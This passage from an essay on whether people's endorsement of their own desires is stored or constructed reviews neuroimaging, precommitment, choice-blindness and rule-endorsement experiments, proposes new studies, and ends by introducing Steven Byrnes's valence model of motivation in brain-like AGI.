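Some recent imaging studies still treat dlPFC activity as a sign of control. *From attributes to value*, the 2025 study of coloured food labels, calls the dlPFC part of a "cognitive control pathway". Its preregistered hypothesis was that red and yellow labels would engage the region because they increase the need for self-regulation. The labels did increase dlPFC activity, which could reflect self-regulation, but they also gave participants more information to consider and may have made the decision more complicated.

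*Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* (2024) locates the dlPFC more carefully, using a separate task in which people had to ignore distracting information. But ignoring a distraction is usually harder and slower, and also requires more control, so a region chosen this way could be responding to difficulty, time or control. Both studies rely on the assumption that the dlPFC regulates value. Cosme and colleagues tested that kind of assumption by comparing a model in which control competes with desire to one in which several influences combine into a single value. The single-value model described dieters' choices better.

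Activity alone could support a claim about control if the researchers matched the decisions for difficulty and response time. To make a claim about endorsement, they would also have to ask a dieter for her judgement of each food, as in the test proposed earlier for the dieters' task. They could then use a program to decode her answer from activity in the dlPFC, including only foods matched for how often she chose them, how quickly, and how strongly she preferred them. If this worked even when no one had told her what to focus on, the dlPFC would contain information about her judgement that her choice did not reveal.

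Disrupting the dlPFC with stimulation could then show what role that information plays. If she took more cake but still said that refusing was better, she would have become more akratic, and the region would help her act on her judgement without being necessary for having it. If her judgement also shifted towards the cake, the region would probably contribute to the judgement itself, or to the weight she gives to health in both judging and choosing.

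## Looking for a brain signal about one's own desires

The food studies measured what people thought of foods and how strongly they preferred them, whereas Frankfurt's unwilling addict has an attitude toward his own craving. No published study appears to have scanned people while they approved or disowned one of their desires, or to have decoded such an attitude from brain activity.

*The Neural Correlates of Desire* (Kawabata and Zeki, 2008) examined first-order desires. The study scanned 18 people as they classified pictures of events, objects and people as desirable, indifferent or undesirable. Activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, rose with how desirable they said a picture was. But a smoker could call a cigarette desirable while wishing not to want it, so these ratings don't show whether people endorse their desires.

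In *The neural basis of meta-volition* (2019), Nachev, Roberts and colleagues studied the ability to suspend one's will and let events guide one's actions. Thirteen people moved their eyes to whichever of two targets caught their attention. One target appeared a few hundredths of a second before the other, usually too short a gap to notice, so anyone who tried to choose deliberately did worse. People whose eyes followed the earlier target more reliably scored lower on a measure of how well the right frontal lobe is connected. Nachev and colleagues conclude that no higher centre governs the will, and that voluntary and automatic processes compete.

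The sample is tiny, and the task counts every source of inconsistency as interference from the will. The task also doesn't involve approving of a desire. Still, the study is a reminder that a desire about a desire needn't occupy a higher level of the brain, since Frankfurt's hierarchy describes what the desires are about.

The closest evidence comes from research on precommitment (giving up options in advance), confidence in one's choices, values that people refuse to sell, and identity.

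### Giving up an option in advance

Someone who locks away her cigarettes seems to be taking a position on her future craving. Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, looked for the neural basis of this kind of precommitment. They tested 58 men outside the scanner and analysed scans from another 20. The men first rated 400 pictures of women in lingerie or swimwear. They then chose repeatedly between seeing a modestly rated picture immediately and waiting about 4, 7 or 10 seconds for a highly rated one. Every trial lasted 19 seconds, so choosing the immediate picture didn't let them finish sooner.

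In one condition, a man could commit himself to waiting, which removed the lesser picture during the delay. In another, he could choose to wait but change his mind at any time, and men often did, especially when the delay was long. The men obtained the better picture more often when they could commit themselves.

The lateral frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, was more active when men made a binding choice to wait than when they made a non-binding one. It showed no detectable activity while they resisted the lesser picture. During binding choices, the vmPFC and the ventral striatum were more active in men who gave in more often when they had to rely on willpower. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC evaluates the benefit of precommitting and the frontopolar cortex acts on that evaluation.

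They also report that men with less willpower gained more from precommitment, but part of this correlation comes from how they measured the gain. They compared precommitment with the average of the other conditions, one of which they also used to measure willpower.

Stimulation studies give better evidence that the frontopolar cortex helps cause precommitment. In *Binding oneself to the mast* (2017), Alexander Soutschek and his colleagues applied a weak current to the scalp above it, of a kind that should make the region more excitable. People then chose to precommit more often. The current did not affect their non-binding decisions, impulse control or preferences among rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues also report in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) over the Frontopolar Cortex (FPC)* (2021) that stimulating the region alters people's demand for precommitment.

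These experiments measure willingness to give up an option. A man who binds himself to wait for a better picture need not object to wanting the other one, just as some of Toussaert's participants paid only to avoid the effort of resisting a story. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, point out that other animals also precommit, and argue that this is best explained by decision processes that discount delayed rewards at different rates. An animal that now prefers the larger reward can secure it by removing the option of the smaller one, without having any attitude to its own desires.

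### Confidence in a preference

To commit themselves sensibly in advance, people need some idea of how stable their preferences are. Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues tested whether stimulating the frontopolar cortex could improve this self-knowledge in *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* (2021). Thirty-seven people made choices such as 8 Swiss francs today or 10 in 20 days. After each choice, they rated from 1 to 20 how confident they were that they had made the best decision given their own preferences. During the task, they received a current that alternated either five or 80 times a second, or a sham treatment.

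The researchers fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve to each person's choices to estimate how much she valued each option. Someone with good insight should report high confidence when her choices follow these values closely and low confidence when her choices are erratic. The slower current strengthened this relationship compared with both alternatives. It did not detectably change how steeply people discounted delayed money or their average confidence.

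The current seems to have affected how accurately people judged their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. A researcher studying endorsement would want the same kind of result, one that changes someone's attitude to a desire without changing the desire itself. However, the faster current also improved accuracy compared with the sham, so the effect may not depend entirely on the rhythm.

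In a second task, the participants could commit to receiving, for example, 10 francs in 68 days, or postpone the decision. Those who postponed chose, 28 days later, between 7 francs immediately and 10 francs after another 40 days. Under the slower current, people's willingness to commit depended more on the risk that their preference would reverse. The evidence for this effect is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with the sham (0.04 to 6.24) only just excludes zero. But people with better insight in the first task also responded more to this risk in the second (r = 0.61).

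In an earlier brain-imaging study, *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2012) scanned people as they chose between snacks and reported their confidence in each choice. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, summarises the result. Activity in the vmPFC followed both the difference in value between the snacks and the person's confidence. Activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further forward and to the side, followed only confidence.

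Confidence is the most instructive comparison for endorsement because it is a second-order quantity. It is about how well a choice fits the chooser's own values, and it can change while the value of the chosen option stays the same. Suppose a cigarette is always worth 8 to a smoker. In the morning she chooses it over a coffee worth 7.5, and at noon she chooses it over a biscuit worth 2. She should be surer of her choice at noon. In a study of how people learn from rewards, *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning* found that a formula of this kind described confidence best:

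Confidence = a × |difference in value| + b × value of the chosen option

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.05, her confidence is (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 8) = 0.45 in the morning and (0.1 × 6) + (0.05 × 8) = 1.0 at noon.

Neither number measures whether she approves of wanting the cigarette. A willing smoker and an unwilling one could each have a confidence of 1.0 at noon. Years of trying to quit might have made the unwilling smoker more certain of how much she wants to smoke. So a brain signal can be second-order and separate from value without being a signal of endorsement.

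The wording of the confidence question also matters. Suppose an akratic dieter takes cake at every opportunity but reports low confidence in each choice because she thinks she chose badly. Under Soutschek and colleagues' method, this would count as poor insight into her preferences, even though she understands them and disapproves of them. Any effect of endorsement on the ratings would be mistaken for error. A researcher could separate insight from endorsement by asking how sure she is that she took what she wanted most, and then how sure she is that she was right to take it.

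Research on confidence also shows that a second-order signal can be hard to interpret even after it is found. When De Martino's laboratory asked people how sure they were of an item's value, rather than of a choice, it again found a signal in the vmPFC but none in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex. *Neural and computational underpinnings* raises the possibility that vmPFC activity reflects the values from which people work out their confidence, rather than confidence itself. An endorsement signal would be open to the same doubt, because activity that predicted a smoker's disapproval of her craving might only reflect her fear of illness, which is one of her reasons for disapproving.

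### Values people refuse to sell

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied commitments that people won't trade for money. They scanned the brains of 32 people while showing them 124 statements, one at a time. The statements formed opposing pairs, from "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are a Coke drinker" to "You believe in God" and "You do not believe in God". Participants only had to read them. Afterwards they saw each pair together and picked the statement that was true of them.

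After the scan, the researchers announced an auction. A participant could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing the opposite of a statement she had chosen, or refuse to sell it. If she named a price, she rolled dice for a number from 1 to 100 and sold the statement if the number was higher. On average, participants put 58.6% of their statements up for sale. Berns and colleagues counted the statements a participant wouldn't sell as her sacred values.

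The researchers then went back to the first set of scans, made before anyone knew about the auction. Statements that a person later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Other studies link the first region with moral judgement and the second with retrieving rules. Statements that people later offered for sale produced more activity in part of the parietal cortex. The researchers found no difference in the vmPFC, and concluded that people retrieve sacred values as rules about right and wrong instead of weighing costs and benefits.

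Participants' later explanations fit this conclusion. Six to fourteen months afterward, they gave right and wrong as the reason for 73% of the choices they had refused to sell, compared with 28% of the others. But the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex might have been retrieving something other than a rule. The two sets of statements also differed in subject, since people were more willing to sell a preference for Pepsi than a belief about killing. Berns and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding statements about matters covered by law, and the ventrolateral difference remained, though it was only just significant (p = .040).

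The lack of a vmPFC difference is particularly weak evidence, because the main comparison could have hidden a value signal. Suppose activity in someone's vmPFC follows value exactly. Being unwilling to kill an innocent person is worth +10 to her, and being willing to is worth −10. Drinking Coke is worth +1 and drinking Pepsi −1. The researchers combined the responses to both statements in each pair, and both pairs average zero, so they would have found no difference between sacred and ordinary values. To find one, they would have to compare the gap in value within each pair, which is 20 for killing and 2 for soft drinks.

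*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes a study in which supporters of an Al Qaeda associate rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Their dlPFCs were less active for sacred values than for others. They also answered faster for sacred values, in 4.7 seconds instead of 5.5, so these decisions may simply have been easier.

Someone can also refuse to sell without endorsing the feeling behind the refusal. Watson gave the example of people who recoil from divorce although they no longer see anything wrong with it. One of them might refuse to sign a statement in favour of divorce because signing would make her feel guilty, even though she wishes it wouldn't. Most of the statements were also about beliefs, habits and actions rather than participants' attitudes to their desires.

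This experiment is valuable because Berns and colleagues recorded brain activity before participants knew they would have to make a decision, then sorted the recordings by what they decided. The same procedure would work for endorsement.

### Identity as a source of value

A proposal in psychology closely resembles the idea that endorsement is ordinary value applied to different content. Berkman, Livingston and Kahn (2017) propose in *Finding the "self" in self-regulation* that people value actions more when the actions fit their sense of who they are. In a commentary, O'Leary (2017) explains that the proposal treats an action's value as a weighted sum of attributes, like the goal values in the dieters' experiment. Identity can be one of those attributes.

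Recall the woman for whom ice cream was worth 1.2 on taste and health alone. Suppose she also thinks of herself as an athlete. She rates ice cream −2 for how well it fits that identity, and gives the rating a weight of 0.7. The new total is:

1.2 + (0.7 × −2) = −0.2

Berkman, Livingston and Kahn predict that identity affects self-control by changing subjective value and activity in the brain systems behind it. They support the model by reinterpreting earlier results that might share this mechanism. A direct test would have to strengthen someone's identity as an athlete, show that her brain's value signal for ice cream fell by the expected amount, and show that this drop explained why she turned it down more often.

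Even a successful test would not show that identity and endorsement are the same. A man might smoke partly because he has thought of himself as a rebel since he was fifteen, but be tired of living up to that image. His identity would then add to the value of a cigarette even though he disowns its influence. Identity may also be less stable than the model requires. In a companion article, Berkman, Livingston and Kahn describe identity as a strong and enduring source of value. In *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation*, Oyserman (2017) argues that the stability of identity is a "useful illusion". If she is right, the same cigarette could gain or lose value depending on which identity the setting brings to mind.

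### The missing experiment

A direct test of endorsement would compare people who want and enjoy something equally but differ in whether they endorse wanting it. Smokers are a good choice because many of them reject their craving and some don't.

The researchers would recruit several hundred daily smokers for a study of "everyday pleasures", so that few would arrive thinking about quitting. On the first day, they would measure wanting by having each smoker rate her craving after a few hours without a cigarette and do a tedious task to earn one. They would measure liking by having her rate her pleasure while smoking it. She would do the same for coffee, sweets and her phone. None of the questions would be about what she thought of these desires.

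On the second day she would lie in a scanner and look at pictures of cigarettes and the other items, mixed with short phrases about herself, such as "you, smoking after dinner". While looking, she would only have to press a button when the text or picture was tilted. She would also choose among snacks so that the researchers could identify her value signal.

Only then would they ask whether she stood behind her desire to smoke. She would think about it in the scanner for a few minutes, soon after a cigarette so that craving didn't sway her, and then answer in private. She would say separately whether smoking was worthwhile, all things considered, and whether she wanted her craving to be what moved her. They would also ask about each of the other desires, but only once.

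The researchers would then pair each smoker who disowned her desire with one who endorsed it and had the same craving, pleasure and cigarette consumption. They would need a lot of pairs, because even with perfect measurements, it takes about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. They should match the smokers on how much they value a cigarette, but not on how they feel at the thought of themselves smoking. If endorsement is a value that people assign to that thought, matching on it would remove the difference the researchers were looking for.

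Finally, they would train a program on some of the pairs to predict the verdict from brain activity recorded before the question, then test it on the rest. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on what smokers later said about their health worries and failed attempts to quit, since the brain activity might reflect only those worries and failures. The table shows the results expected under each hypothesis.

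| Hypothesis | Before the question | During deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement has its own signal | Some activity predicts the verdict even after allowing for the value of the cigarette and of the thought of herself smoking | The same activity continues to predict the verdict |
| Endorsement is ordinary value applied to other content | The value pattern learned from snack choices predicts the verdict when she reads about herself smoking, but not when she sees a cigarette; no other activity improves the prediction | The value of the thought of herself smoking matches her verdict |
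| Deliberation produces the verdict | Nothing predicts the verdict better than her worries, memories and craving do | Prediction improves as she thinks, more slowly when her reasons are evenly balanced |

A mixed result is quite possible. The snack pattern might predict nothing before the question and then match her verdict as she thinks, which would support the last two hypotheses together. A result in the first row would need more checking, because a disowned desire is usually also embarrassing. The researchers should therefore include desires that people stand behind despite being embarrassed by them, such as a fondness for bad television. If the program classified these as disowned, it would be detecting embarrassment. The program should also work on desires it wasn't trained on. For example, a program trained on desires for cigarettes should be able to identify people who disown their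 urge to check their phones.

Matching can't remove every difference between willing and unwilling smokers, who may have had different lives. A further experiment could avoid this problem by trying to change what people endorse. Researchers would recruit people who were content with how often they checked their phones, and scan them before and after they read an article. Half, chosen at random, would read about how designers tuned notifications to create an urge to look. The others would read about how designers tuned the screen to save power, so that both groups would have designers in mind during the second scan. If the first article turned people against the urge without weakening it, a signal specific to endorsement should change in those people while their response to the phone stayed the same.

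## Testing whether endorsement is stored or constructed

Even if a brain scan can predict that a smoker will disown her craving, we don't know whether she had already formed that judgment or would form it only when asked. Psychologists and economists have studied a similar question about preferences since the 1970s, mostly with gambles, photographs and opinion surveys. Hardly any of this work concerns desires about desires, but its methods would transfer easily.

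### Four tests of a stored verdict

If the smoker already has a verdict on her craving when a researcher asks for it, that verdict should pass four tests:

- It exists before she deliberates. Something in her brain represents the verdict itself, and not only her reasons for it.
- It survives changes in order and wording. She gives the same answer whether the researcher mentions her health or her father first, and whether he asks if she accepts her craving or if she rejects it.
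- It predicts what she will conclude, and does so better than her reasons alone would.
- Changing it changes her conclusion. If someone could alter the verdict but leave her reasons as they were, she would answer differently.

Experimenters can easily vary the order and wording of the questions, but a consistent answer is weak evidence that endorsement is stored, since someone who reasons reliably can reach the same verdict afresh each time. Altering the verdict itself would be more convincing because it would show whether a stored verdict has any effect. Nobody knows how to do that in the brain, but experimenters can alter what people believe their verdict was.

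An inconsistent answer is more informative. Suppose researchers give several thousand people the same reasons for and against keeping a habit, and choose at random which of two orders each person hears them in. Afterwards, 70% of those who heard the first order endorse the habit, compared with 45% of those who heard the other. Let *a* be the share of people who would endorse it after either order, *b* the share who would do so only after the first, and *c* the share who would do so only after the other:

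a + b = 0.70

a + c = 0.45

Subtracting gives b − c = 0.25, so *b* is at least 0.25, and at least a quarter of the verdicts depend on order. The share could be as high as 85%, if *c* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.55. Equal percentages wouldn't prove that verdicts are stable, because the two orders might sway equal numbers of people in opposite directions.

Even so, a person could already have had a verdict and abandoned it after a persuasive last argument, so order effects are better evidence of how firmly people hold a verdict than of whether they had one beforehand.

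### Preferences that depend on the question

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known evidence that preferences depend on how someone asks about them in 1971. One of their pairs of bets was:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. People often chose to play the safer bet, but when they put a price on each bet, they usually priced the long shot higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with real payments and better controls, but they replicated it.

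The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Lichtenstein, Slovic and others argued that people often construct a preference when they need one, using a method that depends on how they are asked.

But a reversal doesn't show that people had no preference beforehand. In later work, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot. So someone might have a settled preference for the safer bet but be bad at expressing it in dollars. People also probably had no stored preference between two bets they had never seen, so the result is better evidence about how they answer new questions than about how they answer ones they have already considered.

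A researcher who measured endorsement with payments could face the same problem. A smoker might say that she would rather lose her craving for cigarettes than her urge to check her phone, yet offer more money to lose the phone urge. The researcher would then have to decide which answer, if either, to count as her verdict.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues gave people a false record of their own choices. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

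People noticed the switch immediately only 13% of the time. Even counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, they detected only about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, with about as much detail and confidence as when they explained real choices. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

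The researchers next tested moral and political opinions, because few people care which of two strangers is prettier. In a study published in 2012, they had 160 people fill in a survey, then secretly reversed two of the statements each person had answered. For example, someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would see that she had apparently agreed that they should be allowed to. When the experimenter asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

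Some people who didn't object to the altered answers may only have been too polite or embarrassed to do so. In two experiments published in 2018, Thomas Strandberg and his colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. People corrected about half of the altered answers in the first experiment. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if they had given arguments for them. Politeness in the first session can't easily explain this shift.

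These results come closest to testing what happens when someone alters a verdict. What people believe they concluded last time influences what they conclude next, but partly by leading them to invent new arguments, so the experimenters didn't keep people's reasons fixed. What people believe they answered can also differ from what they endorsed.

If a researcher alters a person's answer and she objects that she never gave it, she must be comparing it with something, such as her memory of filling in the form or a settled opinion. A smoker who has tried to quit six times would probably object if told that she had described herself as content with her craving. A smoker who had never thought about her craving might instead start explaining why she was content with it, and feel a little more content the following week.

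### When choosing changes the preference

People can also come to prefer something because they really did choose it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose between two of them, and rate them again. When people choose between items they rated similarly, their rating of the chosen item tends to rise and their rating of the rejected one tends to fall. Psychologists call this growing gap "spreading" and for decades took it as proof that choosing changes preferences.

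Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives more information about what the person already preferred. Suppose someone rates two posters 5 each, but her real opinion of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Half the time, her real opinions differ, and she chooses the poster she values at 6 over the one she values at 4. The other half of the time, they are equal, and she picks either.

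If her second ratings are accurate, the chosen poster will average 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. It will look as though choosing raised one rating and lowered the other by half a point each, even though her opinions haven't changed.

Researchers can correct for this by having a second group rate the posters twice before choosing. Their choice comes too late to affect the ratings, so any spreading must come from imprecision. If people who choose between the two ratings show more spreading than this group, the extra spreading is a real change in preference. Another method is blind choice, in which people pick between options they can't identify, so their choice can't reflect what they already preferred.

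*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) notes that spreading also occurs in blind-choice experiments, where Chen and Risen's objection shouldn't apply. It also shows that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect, although its result holds in a particular case. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the results of studies designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that the effect is real.

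Endorsing one's taste in posters is different from liking a poster more, but if endorsement behaves similarly, a smoker's first verdict could help produce her second. If a researcher asked her for a verdict on Monday, she might construct one on the spot, and by Thursday have it stored and be ready to defend it. A researcher who first met her on Thursday could correctly conclude that her verdict existed before he asked, but he would be wrong to assume that she had held it for years.

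### Endorsing a rule and breaking it

Some economists think that people's general standards are more stable than their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with six rules, or axioms, of rational choice. They showed 110 people a diagram of each rule and asked whether they wanted the rule used to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves. If they picked a rule, it might later be used to choose a lottery for them, and they would receive whatever that lottery paid, so they had a reason to pick only rules they agreed with.

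The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules when facing them. Finally, each participant saw every case in which she had broken a rule she had picked. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

To find out whether people would simply agree to any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each one. For example, the opposite of the second rule in the table is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. The table shows what people did. Its last three columns give percentages of violations, leaving out the few violations that ended in some other combination.

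| Rule | People who picked it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a third option doesn't change which of two she picks | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If she picks A over B and B over C, she picks A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| She makes the same choice every time | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| She picks a lottery whose chances are better at every level of prize | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
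| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change her pick | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Replacing a part that both lotteries share doesn't change her pick | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six rules | About 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | About 10% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices in favour of one or the other, they sided with the rule 79% of the time. One participant wrote that her inconsistent choices had been "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that she had switched them all to follow the rule. But people changed their choices to fit the rule in fewer than half of all violations. Tiredness may explain some of the cases where they didn't. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

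The pattern also did not appear in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, in which 500 people considered only the rule about mixing lotteries. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit the opposite rule at the same rate.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data, accounting for the fact that some people contributed many more violations than others. They found that people reliably favoured a rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, those in the first two rows of the table. They then tested the rule about removing a third option on 451 new people online. On average, people who had picked and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but people still left most violations of a rule they said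 they wanted uncorrected. And 51% of participants had picked the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them either didn't understand the rules or would have agreed to anything.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to see that they have broken the more complicated rules. Another possibility is that they see it and don't mind. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested this with 237 people. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison, and showed half of the participants the lotteries in a format that made reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. For example:

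| Chance of this outcome | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. So the rule about better chances favours the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first lottery would get nothing and see that the second would have paid €30. If she dreads that regret, she has a reason to break the rule.

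In this experiment, only 40% of people picked the rule about replacing a shared part, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The difference suggests that people's opinions of general rules also depend on how researchers present them. Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues thought they could interpret clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They counted a violation as intentional if the person ended up both rejecting the rule and breaking it. This may overstate the intentional share, because someone who had never picked the rule and changed nothing out of boredom would also count.

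### Reconsidering a retirement plan

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also asked people to resolve conflicts among their choices, but did not first ask them to approve any rules. They had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each student saw the same underlying gambles in seven formats, such as a two-stage gamble or a single gamble with the same overall chances. The researchers later showed students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations.

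Students could keep both choices, change either one, or swap the two. The researchers also asked about pairs that already agreed, to find out whether the question alone would make students change their answers. The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made revisions that removed the conflict in 46% of conflicting pairs. Students changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed.

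These students were inconsistent in 22.4% of the comparisons where they could have been at the beginning of the first session, and in 8.4% by the end of the second. One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students still chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and they may have thought that this ought to matter.

Their reasons for revising give some support to both sides. In 46% of cases they said their first choice had been a mistake, which suggests they already had a standard and failed to apply it. In another 38% they selected "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." If that was true, the questions produced the preference instead of revealing it.

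Benjamin and colleagues also used the second session to check whether students returned to the same preferences. A student could choose consistently within each session but still change her preferences between them, for example by being cautious throughout in March and bold throughout in April. Students made the same choice in both sessions 68.1% of the time before any reconsideration and 72.2% of the time after it. Disagreement between the sessions fell by only about an eighth, while inconsistency had fallen by almost two-thirds.

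Most students faced different sums of money in the two sessions, which could justify some of the disagreement between their choices. But even when the sums were the same, students' choices in the two sessions matched only 77.7% of the time after they reconsidered, up from 72.5% before. Reflection did much more to make each student's choices consistent with one another than to make students repeat the same choices across sessions.

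### Stored standards and new verdicts

Perhaps people store general standards and use them to construct verdicts on particular cases. The dieter might remember that she doesn't want cravings to run her life, but have to work out whether that rules out a slice of cake at her sister's wedding. Her verdict on the cake could then depend on what came to mind first, even if her standard was stable.

If endorsement is stored, people who hold a standard should follow it more often than people who don't, even without a reminder. The lottery experiments found no sign of this. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people broke rules they had picked 30% of the time and rules they hadn't picked 24% of the time. The corresponding figures were 41% and 39% in Herweg and colleagues' experiment, and 18% and 19% in Bayle and colleagues'. None of these differences was statistically significant.

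The evidence better fits a weaker version of the idea, in which a standard affects a verdict only when the person sees how it applies. This would explain why people broke rules they had picked and then changed some of their choices when they saw the conflict. It also fits the food studies' finding that a reminder about health can change what people choose.

However, these experiments don't show that the standards were stored. Few of the participants are likely to have considered before whether removing a third lottery should affect their choice between the other two. Nielsen and Rehbeck made them wait at least 30 seconds before answering, which is long enough to form an opinion on the spot. A standard that someone already lives by, such as a vegetarian's refusal to eat meat, is much more likely to be stored, as is a policy in Bratman's sense.

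To test this idea, a researcher could ask several hundred people which general standards for their desires they agree with, such as "I don't want to act on urges that a company designed me to have". A month later, she would ask them to judge situations they hadn't considered, after reminding only half of them of the standard. If people store the standard but don't always think to apply it, the reminder should bring their judgments closer to it, mostly among those who had agreed with it.

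She could then give some participants a good argument against the statement. If participants construct their verdicts from the statement, those who changed their minds about it should also reach different verdicts on situations the argument didn't cover. If only their opinion of the statement changed, their verdicts probably didn't come from it.

### Reflection that changes its own rules

Reflection can also change people's standards for how to think. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes describes someone trying to work out what is right. She may think about a suffering child, but she may also think "I should trust my gut more" and like the idea, which will change how she reflects from then on. Byrnes concludes that the views she ends up with may depend on the path her thinking takes, and that she may never settle on any.

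He contrasts this with mathematics, where a set of axioms has the same consequences no matter which theorem someone proves first. But reflection keeps changing what a person wants, including how she wants to reflect, so her starting point need not determine a unique result.

Consider the smoker who is nursing her father. Suppose that when she trusts her gut, she feels disgust and rejects her craving. When she lists reasons for and against, she concludes that smoking is worth it for now. What happens next depends on what each way of thinking leads her to believe about how to think:

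- Her gut feeling may be that making lists is how she fools herself, while her list may include the thought that her disgust is left over from school lessons. Each method then supports itself. She will end up rejecting the craving if she starts with her gut and accepting it if she starts with a list.
- Her list may remind her that her past lists led to bad decisions, so she decides to trust her gut. But her gut may be uneasy about settling something so important by feeling alone, so she goes back to the list. In that case she will go round in circles.
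- Both methods may favour making a list. She will then accept the craving wherever she starts.

This is a problem for defining endorsement as what someone would stand behind after reflecting under stated conditions. If each method of reflection supports itself, the conditions have to include which method she starts with. If her verdict keeps switching, specifying how long she reflects will produce an answer, but reflecting slightly longer might produce the opposite one. This can happen whether or not she started with a stored verdict, since she might abandon it while reflecting.

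Byrnes offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence of how often it happens. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that students' choices moved back and forth during a session. But the students answered the same kind of question each time and had little opportunity to change how they reflected, so the experiment did not test his idea.

A better test would randomly assign people to read an essay in favour of either trusting intuition or reasoning carefully. Neither essay would mention the participants' own habits. Participants would then spend several weeks thinking, however they liked, about a desire they were unsure of, and report each week their verdict and how they had reached it. If the two groups' verdicts differed at first and then converged, the starting point would matter little in the long run. If the verdicts still differed at the end, at least some people would have more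 than one possible end point. Someone who kept switching both her verdict and her method might have no end point.

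## How endorsement arises in a model of brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn to do almost anything a person can, or AGI). He thinks engineers may one day build an AGI that learns and chooses using algorithms like the brain's, and that they would then need to know how to give it some motives and not others. So he has tried to work out where people's motives come from, including their motives about their own motives. His account is a detailed version of the hypothesis that endorsement is ordinary value applied to different content. He publishes it in blog posts, which readers dispute in the comments and he revises when he changes his mind.

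### Thoughts, guesses and innate drives

In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes distinguishes a part of the brain that generates thoughts from a part that evaluates them. A thought can be a plan, a memory, an image or a mixture of these. A person's perceptions and knowledge limit the thoughts she can have. For example, she can imagine a cat on her empty desk but can't think that she is looking at one.

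The brain then gives the thought a valence, a single number that can be positive or negative. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it includes a plan to move right now, she will probably carry it out. If the valence is negative, her brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to how some bacteria navigate, swimming straight while conditions improve and turning in a random direction when conditions get worse.

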